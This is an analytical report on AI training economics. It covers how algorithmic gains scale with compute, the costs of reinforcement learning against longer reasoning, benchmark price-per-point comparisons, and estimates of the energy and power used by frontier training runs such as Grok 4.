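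Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. As compute C increased, the reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for modern transformers and as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. For a transformer without most of the post-2017 improvements, it fell as C^(−0.089), almost the same rate as for the modern one.

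When two methods have different exponents, the advantage of one over the other changes with compute. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067) to match a transformer trained with C, so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

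Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023.

| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split of parameters and data | 352 times |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, so a university group with a small budget would have seen far slower progress than a large company, even with access to the same methods.

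The largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves had to be extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curve fixed at the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better if they were tuned as much as transformers have been. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but only a rough estimate of its size in 2023.

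### How both estimates can hold

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. In their data, later models also tended to be much larger. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, each year's larger models beat the old trend by a wider margin, and the difference appears as an effect of time in a formula with fixed exponents.

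*The nature of LLM algormithic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with an imaginary field that switches to transformers in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards. If developers keep building larger transformers, the method of Ho and colleagues would still show algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues quantify the effect using the growth in compute for notable models, which was 4.1-fold a year. Along that path, the efficiency advantage of a fixed mixture-of-experts transformer design over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary dense transformer stays at twofold.

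Both findings can therefore be right. The frontier models of 2023 may well have needed thousands of times less compute than LSTMs of equal quality would have, as the eight-month halving implies. But small models would have missed most of that reduction, and it came largely from two changes rather than a steady series of inventions. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, well within the uncertainty of either study.

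The regression on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence in the same direction. When Mertens and colleagues let the compute coefficient vary by period, it rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and then 0.80, as it would if newer methods helped more at larger scale, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

Better data is the main source of gains that neither study isolates. The blog post considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Its writer, who claims no expertise in training models, guesses that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold drop in cost, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient software for 2.5 and better data for 8. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that the post underrates training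 methods, citing families of open models whose scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, imply a saving of more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data.

Energy forecasters can't assume that the eight-month rate will continue if compute stops growing, because much of the past gain may have depended on that growth. They also can't assume that the next frontier model will need less energy, because developers have so far used the efficiency gains to build better models.

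### The records since 2025

Since 2025, scores have risen much faster than the regression would predict from larger training runs. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

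The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video animation and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November.

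The table converts both rises into log-odds and applies the coefficient from MMLU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Rise in best score | Gain in log-odds | Compute multiple at 0.79 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% to 97.6% in 14 months | 6.6 | 270 million |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | 3.3 | 16,000 |

Pre-training compute grew far less than that. At the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year, it would have grown about fivefold over either period. For that growth alone to explain the rise on the Remote Labor Index, the coefficient would have to be about 5, more than six times the one for MMLU-Pro. The coefficient differs between tests, and the revision of FrontierMath makes its two scores less comparable, but neither is likely to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

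The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed maximum, so its scores do not convert into log-odds. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including these two, met the standard expected of an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

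Much of the recent improvement probably comes from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better data and better tools for agents. Outsiders can't yet tell how much each contributed. Developers rarely publish the compute behind their leading models, and Denain's chart leaves out OpenAI's o1 for that reason. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because their data did not include the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models back, compute remained the largest factor in frontier progress, but its share fell.

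## Costing reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pre-training, a developer can use more compute to improve a model's answers in two ways. Reinforcement learning (RL) continues the training, with problems to solve instead of text to predict. Longer reasoning leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the extra compute to answer each question. The model can write more before it answers, make several attempts, or run as multiple agents working in parallel.

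### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In the usual form of RL for reasoning, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable. If every attempt gets the same mark, the model learns nothing from that problem.

For a model with N parameters, generating an attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, with up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. This takes up to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per problem and produces 16 scores, one per attempt. In pre-training, the same compute would cover about 300,000 tokens, and the model would learn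 from every one. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does.

Developers could accept this inefficiency because they started with so little RL. RL training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues estimate at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

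### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early stages, as developers already do for pre-training. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB200 chips and measured the pass rate, the average share of attempts that were right, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

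R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the logistic curve used for benchmark scores, rescaled to run from R₀ to A.

For the researchers' best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2. With that value, a run achieves 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else. The ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model was a pass rate of about 61%.

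| Choices that moved the ceiling | Choices that mainly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | Whether the chips keep writing attempts while others train |
| Maximum length of the reasoning | How the algorithm averages errors over tokens and problems |
| Number of problems in each training step | How it rescales the rewards |
| The formula that turns rewards into parameter changes | Which problems it stops repeating |
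| Numerical precision in the final layer | Penalties for long answers |

More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one set-up. But when Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, and most of the differences were in speed. Some of the fixes probably solve the same problem, so each matters less once the others are in place.

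Short tests can favour the wrong training settings. Raising the limit on reasoning from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate, and larger batches had the same effect. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Pre-training and RL are therefore partly complementary, since a better starting model gains more from each GPU-hour of RL.

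The predictions held up well, but the extrapolations were far shorter than the one that Chinchilla confirmed. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the pass rate at 100,000. For the mixture-of-experts model, the extrapolation ran from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve provides little evidence of how far the skill carries over to other work.

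### Comparing RL with longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. One showed accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for reasoning before each answer. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes with no numbers on them, and the points in each plot lay close to a straight line.

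Ord read the slopes from these plots. Both axes span a factor of about 100, but over that range longer reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later OpenAI plot covered four orders of magnitude of RL compute, from early o1 training to o3. In log-odds, the three slopes are:

| Where the compute went | Increase in compute | Accuracy on AIME | Gain in log-odds per tenfold increase |
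|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 1.39 |
| RL, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 0.69 |
| RL, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 0.76 |

For the same gain, RL compute must therefore increase by roughly the square of the factor needed for reasoning length. Tripling the reasoning length gives about the same gain as using ten times the RL compute, and reasoning 100 times as long gives about the same gain as 10,000 times the RL compute. On several benchmarks, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5. These comparisons also fit the pattern if each model had ten times the RL compute of the one before.

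Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Two earlier estimates suggest that using 100 times the pre-training compute, about the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, improves a model as much as letting it reason 1,000 times longer. By the square rule, matching that step with RL alone would take a million times the RL compute. Ord argued in October 2025 that developers had already made one millionfold increase at little cost, because they started from almost nothing, and that a second was out of reach. One more tenfold increase might be affordable, but cheap gains from RL would end after that.

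Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence is too thin to support such a precise rate. The evidence consists of a few data points from one company's early models, plotted on axes without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. To show how much methods can matter, Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues, whose recipe improved with compute more than twice as steeply as a common older one. If frontier models gained as much, raising AIME accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times, the same multiple as for longer reasoning.

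The curve in Khatri and colleagues' experiments looks far steeper than Ord's lines, since a tenfold increase in compute takes a run from half of its possible gain to nearly all of it, but it covers only one run, with one model and one set of problems, under a low ceiling. A developer that moves to a new recipe, a larger model or harder problems whenever a curve flattens could produce the long, shallow line that Ord measured. The square rule describes OpenAI's models up to 2025 fairly well, but it is a poor basis for predicting when RL will stop being worthwhile.

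### Longer answers, more attempts and more agents

RL also made longer reasoning useful. In one example, Ord found that a reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the model it came from, and that the extra tokens contributed more to the gain than RL did at a fixed length. Training compute rose by only about 1%, while the compute for each answer rose 30-fold. Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs, partly because harder tasks have more steps.

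Repeated attempts multiply the compute in the same way, but their value depends on whether something can pick out the right answer. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt and that a perfect checker is available, such as a program that verifies a proof. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 5% of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 51% with 14 attempts, 90% with 45 and 99% with 90. A model that is usually wrong can thus become reliable, using 90 times the compute. In practice, the gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. More attempts don't help if p is zero.

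An imperfect checker sets a limit that more attempts can't raise. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers limits accuracy to 84%, and one that wrongly accepts 5% limits it to 51%. More attempts do not raise these limits, so the developer needs a better checker or a better model to exceed them.

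When no checker is available, a common method is to take the model's most frequent answer. This works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of 101 attempts lowers its accuracy to 2%. Extra attempts are therefore much more useful for software with good tests and mathematics with formal proofs than for open questions of judgement.

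Many agents can also divide a task, which saves time if the parts are independent. Dividing the task doesn't save compute, because each agent has to read the background for its part, and another agent has to combine the results.

### The price of a percentage point

o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzles, give an unusually clean price for repeated attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the foundation that runs the test, reports two settings on the same 100 private puzzles.

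| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so all the extra money went on more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra $4,533 per puzzle raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or $384 per point, compared with 35 cents per point for the first 75.7. Each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000, whereas ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve one.

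Log-odds rose by 0.36 for each tenfold increase in compute, about a quarter of o1's rate for longer reasoning on AIME. The tests differ, but one would expect a lower rate without a reliable checker. ARC Prize suggests that o3 wrote its solutions as instructions in ordinary language, which a computer can't run to test them, so another model had to judge them. On a separate public set, o3 failed about 9% of the puzzles after 1,024 attempts, including some that people find straightforward.

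OpenAI never sold this preview version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated these dollar figures using the later price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The ratio of 170 between the two settings does not depend on that price.

Developers now usually let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. The next table shows the price of moving up a setting on two 2026 models. The Claude Opus 4.8 figures are from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Claude Fable 5.1 figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index.

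| Model and test | Change of setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1 | Low to medium | 88.0% to 91.5% | $0.67 to $0.91 | $0.07 |
| | Medium to high | 91.5% to 92.0% | $0.91 to $1.04 | $0.26 |
| | High to max | 92.0% to 92.5% | $1.04 to $2.33 | $2.58 |
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | Low to medium | 62.2% to 71.7% | $1.68 to $2.39 | $0.08 |
| | Medium to high | 71.7% to 72.1% | $2.39 to $2.74 | $0.85 |
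| Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | Extra high to max | 65 to 66 | $2.72 to $3.76 | $1.04 |

The last increase in the reasoning setting takes many more tokens per point gained than the first. From its lowest setting to its highest, Fable 5.1 rose from 58 to 66 on the index and used 11 times as many tokens. Half a point is less than one puzzle in a hundred, so the estimates for the last increases are rough, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same levelling-off as typical of reasoning models.

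The choice of model can matter more than the setting. Days after those figures came out, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on a rescaled version of the index, at about 40% of the cost per task. On ARC-AGI-1, Opus 4.8 at low effort scored slightly more than o3 had with 1,024 attempts, for 67 cents instead of $4,560. That 6,800-fold drop in cost exaggerates the usual rate of progress because o3's high setting was poor value. Opus 4.8 cost about one-fortieth as much as o3's cheaper setting and scored 12 points more.

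Prices on ARC-AGI-2 are also relevant to Ord's argument that longer reasoning must supply most future gains. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize (2025). A system that repeatedly refined the answers of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% at $30 a task. Opus 4.8 at medium effort later scored 71.7% at $2.39. This was almost twice the score of Opus 4.5 for nearly the same price, so most of the gain came from a better or more efficient model rather than from higher spending on each answer.

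More reasoning can reduce the total cost of long interactive tasks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of complete test runs in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only its own notes between moves, and in one where it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Effort setting | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
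|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both columns, presumably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more than any change in effort and cut token use by 49% on the games that both set-ups solved. An estimate that multiplies tokens per step by a fixed number of steps would miss both effects.

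ARC Prize's puzzles can no longer separate the leading models. Its *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions in November 2026, so the price of a further point means little. Extra reasoning effort may be worth much more on harder tasks, where scores are still well below the maximum.

### Paying once or paying every time

A developer pays for RL before anyone uses the model, and every later answer benefits without extra compute. Longer reasoning adds a cost to each question. Ord points out that high volume spreads the cost of training over more users but doesn't reduce the cost of reasoning per question. However, users can save longer reasoning for the questions that need it, and nobody has to raise the money in advance.

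When the two methods give the same gain, the number of answers at which RL becomes cheaper is

break-even answers = extra training compute ÷ extra compute per answer

Suppose a model used 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, Ord's rough figure for models of o3's generation, and has 100 billion active parameters. Writing a 5,000-token answer then takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. By Ord's rule, the developer can get the same gain either by multiplying RL compute by ten or by tripling the length of the reasoning, which adds 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to every answer.

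| RL compute before the increase | Extra training compute (FLOP) | Break-even answers | Time at a billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 9 × 10²³ | 450 million | 11 hours |
| 10% of pre-training | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 billion | 4.5 days |
| Equal to pre-training | 9 × 10²⁵ | 45 billion | 45 days |
| Ten times pre-training | 9 × 10²⁶ | 450 billion | 15 months |

In the first row, total training compute rises by only 9%, so early RL needed little extra compute for the gains it brought. In the third row, it rises 5.5-fold. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had reached this point, and Ord thought the other leading developers were close to it. Even with that increase, a service with a billion suitable answers a day would recover the compute in about six weeks. One with ten million a day would need 12 years, far longer than any model stays in use. Further RL therefore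 favours companies with the most users, and a smaller company would do better to have its model reason for longer.

The count should include only answers that would otherwise need the longer reasoning. If one question in ten needs it, the break-even time is ten times as long. The result also depends on Ord's rate, which is uncertain. If the slope were twice as steep, tripling the reasoning would match only three times the RL compute, and every figure in the last three columns would be 4.5 times smaller.

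More pre-training is a third option. By the estimates Ord cites, it takes about 2.2 times the pre-training compute to match a tenfold increase in RL. Scaling RL therefore takes less extra compute until RL reaches about an eighth of pre-training compute. This is only a rough guide, because a larger pre-trained model may also need more compute for each answer, and Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that pre-training and RL work better together.

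The cost of reaching a given level of reasoning ability also falls over time. Ord asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the price of running agents is rising along with the length of the tasks they can do. Epoch AI objects that this analysis follows only models that were the best available at release, so it misses how quickly other models match them at lower cost. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five to tenfold a year.

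If that rate continued and use stayed constant, the cost of providing a given ability forever would equal five to seven months of today's bill. Waiting would then often be better than doing a large RL run to save on reasoning. But use is growing, and part of the fall in cost comes from new training that developers must pay for, such as distilling large models into small ones. Epoch AI warns that these small models tend to be brittle and do best on benchmarks, so the cost of dependable work may be falling more slowly.

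## Estimating the energy and power of a training run

Whatever mix of pre-training and reinforcement learning a developer chooses, the electricity it uses depends on how long the chips run and how much power they draw. Two formulas convert FLOP into energy:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

energy in kWh = chip-hours × kilowatts per chip × average share of that power drawn × PUE

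If the developer has published only parameters and tokens, 6ND supplies the FLOP.

### What goes into the formulas

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared, puts utilisation at 30–40% for most large training runs. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

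The power per chip has to include the equipment around it. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. In a large cluster, networking and other equipment raise this to about 1,500 watts per chip, according to EPRI. Servers rarely draw their maximum for long, and Epoch AI uses an average of three-quarters of peak power during training.

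PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. The rest of the power goes mostly to cooling and losses in power conversion. EPRI gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centres, compared with an industry average of 1.55 in 2022. PUE can't fall below 1, so an operator already at 1.1 can save at most another 9% of the facility's power by lowering it.

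The overheads use more power than the chips themselves. For sites with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building at full load. The product is 2.44, so the chips account for 41% of peak power.

### A worked estimate for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI trained it on H100s at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. At 35% utilisation it sustains 3.46 × 10¹⁴, so the run takes 1.44 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or 401 million chip-hours.

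| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Chip-hours | 351 million | 401 million | 468 million |
| Power per chip, with server and network | 1.275 kW | 1.42 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Average share of that power drawn | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Energy | 345 GWh | 513 GWh | 685 GWh |

The middle case gives a useful rule of thumb for H100s: about 1 GWh for every 10²⁴ FLOP.

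The power needed depends on how many chips share the work, and xAI has not said how many it used. With 200,000 chips, the middle case takes 84 days at an average of 256 megawatts and a peak of 341 megawatts. With 100,000, it takes twice as long at half the power. The power per chip can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus had a computing load of 278 megawatts in February 2025, when the site had about 200,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip.

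Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 310 GWh, which is below the low case. It uses the same power per chip, average draw and PUE as the middle case, and differs only in the chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes 246 million, which would require 57% utilisation to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far above the usual range. xAI may have done some of the training with 8-bit numbers, which could explain the difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's maximum in that format as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at that rate 246 million hours would need only 29% utilisation. The chip-hour and FLOP figures may also be inconsistent with each other. Epoch AI estimated the chip-hours by scaling up from what it knew of Grok 3, and it describes xAI's public statements as often vague.

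Reinforcement learning could make the true figure higher. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. If half of the total compute ran at 15% utilisation and the other half at 35%, the run would take 669 million chip-hours and, at the same power per chip, 855 GWh. That would occupy 200,000 chips for 139 days, nearly all the time between Colossus reaching that size and Grok 4's release, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. It may well be lower, because chips draw less power when they do less arithmetic. A range of 300 to 700 GWh is reasonable, with a small chance of more.

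Epoch AI compares Grok 4's training energy with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison counts all energy, including petrol, heating fuel and industry, at about 81,000 kWh per person. The homes in a town that size, perhaps 1,600 of them, use only about 17 GWh of electricity a year. In household electricity, 310 GWh would supply about 29,500 American homes for a year, and the middle case would supply 49,000.

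### How estimates go wrong

The best-known error is in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that one Google project had caused emissions equivalent to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. The project was an automated search for a better transformer design, in which a program trained and compared many candidates. The researchers didn't have Google's records, so they assumed that the candidates were full-size and were trained on ordinary Nvidia chips in an average American data centre.

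Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, corrected the 284-tonne estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The search had used much smaller trial models than assumed, which alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centres were also far more efficient than assumed. Altogether the estimate was 88 times too high, and the corrected figure was 3.2 tonnes. Many writers had also misquoted the 284 tonnes as the footprint of training a single model. Strubell and colleagues had estimated only about 0.65 tonnes for one training run of BERT, a widely used language model.

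Today the largest uncertainty is usually the FLOP count, because developers of leading models rarely publish it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an extreme case. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its benchmark scores, while EPRI suggests about 2 × 10²⁶ because OpenAI called the model a new order of magnitude of compute. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ in their regression. By the rule of thumb for H100s, these estimates imply about 64, 200 and 4,000 GWh. Epoch AI's benchmark method was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute, so even a careful inference leaves the energy uncertain by about that much.

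Wrong assumptions about the hardware cause smaller errors but are easier to make. Counting only the chip's 700 watts would cut the middle estimate for Grok 4 from 513 to 253 GWh. Using the H100's 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would halve the 513 GWh estimate.

### The experiments behind a final run

These estimates cover only the final run. To find out how much compute developers use for other work, Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute. They calculated chip-hours with the formula above, then multiplied them by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour instead of by power. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents the companies filed before selling shares in January 2026.

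| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. If energy use were proportional to spending, developing a model would take roughly four to ten times as much energy in total as its final training run.

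That multiplier is only a rough guide, because the shares measure spending rather than compute or energy. A dollar of research buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after failed jobs. Energy use per dollar probably falls less than FLOP per dollar, since idle servers still draw power. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because about 40% of its final-run spending is an estimate for one video model, and excluding its video models lowers the share to about 12%.

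The multiplier is also hard to apply to other companies. Applying it to the middle case for Grok 4 gives 2.3 to 5.3 TWh, but 200,000 H100s would use only about 2.2 TWh in a full year. xAI therefore probably used a larger share of its compute for final runs than these three developers did, unless it did much of its research elsewhere.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Each year, the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold, while the power needed to train them has slightly more than doubled. Better chips and longer runs account for the difference.

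Arithmetic per watt improved by about 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, according to EPRI. It improved by 26% a year across a broader set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more arithmetic per watt than the H100, released two years earlier, which is a gain of 27% a year. The 25-fold gain Nvidia has advertised applies to particular inference jobs. One analysis that EPRI cites found that the current kind of processor could improve another 50- to 1,000-fold before reaching physical limits. At 30% a year, even the 50-fold gain would take 15 years.

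Longer runs spread the same work over more time, so they need fewer chips at once. They reduce power but not energy. Putting the three rates together gives

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows fourfold a year, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. The measured factor since 2018 is 2.2. Energy is power multiplied by run length, so the energy of the largest run grows faster, by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9, each year.

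For its forecast to 2030, EPRI changed two of the rates. It assumed that efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year, where the upper figure allows for a switch to 8-bit training, and that growth in run length would slow to 10–20% a year. It kept compute growing 4.2-fold a year. Random sampling from these ranges showed power growing 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, with a middle estimate of 2.6-fold. The fitted trend was about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025. Five years of growth would raise that to 4.1 gigawatts at the lower rate and 16.4 gigawatts at the higher rate, matching the published range of 4–16 gigawatts for the largest run in 2030.

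A difference of 0.7 in the yearly rate becomes a fourfold difference after five years. The rates also affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, developers may buy more chips to keep compute growing, or accept slower growth. More efficient chips may lead them to train larger models instead of using less power. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much electricity.

### How long a run can last

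GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for about 120. Run length can't keep growing indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose that a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts T years. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and the run is stuck with those available at its start, then

effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

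This reaches its maximum at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, and that the amount of arithmetic a dollar of hardware buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's result, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months.

Training runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if power grew about 2.9-fold a year. If power kept growing 2.3-fold a year, compute growth would slow to about 3.2-fold a year.

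### The forecast against the sites built since

Developers now have sites far larger than Colossus was in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November 2026, counting computing equipment but not cooling:

| Site | Main user | Computing load (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 |
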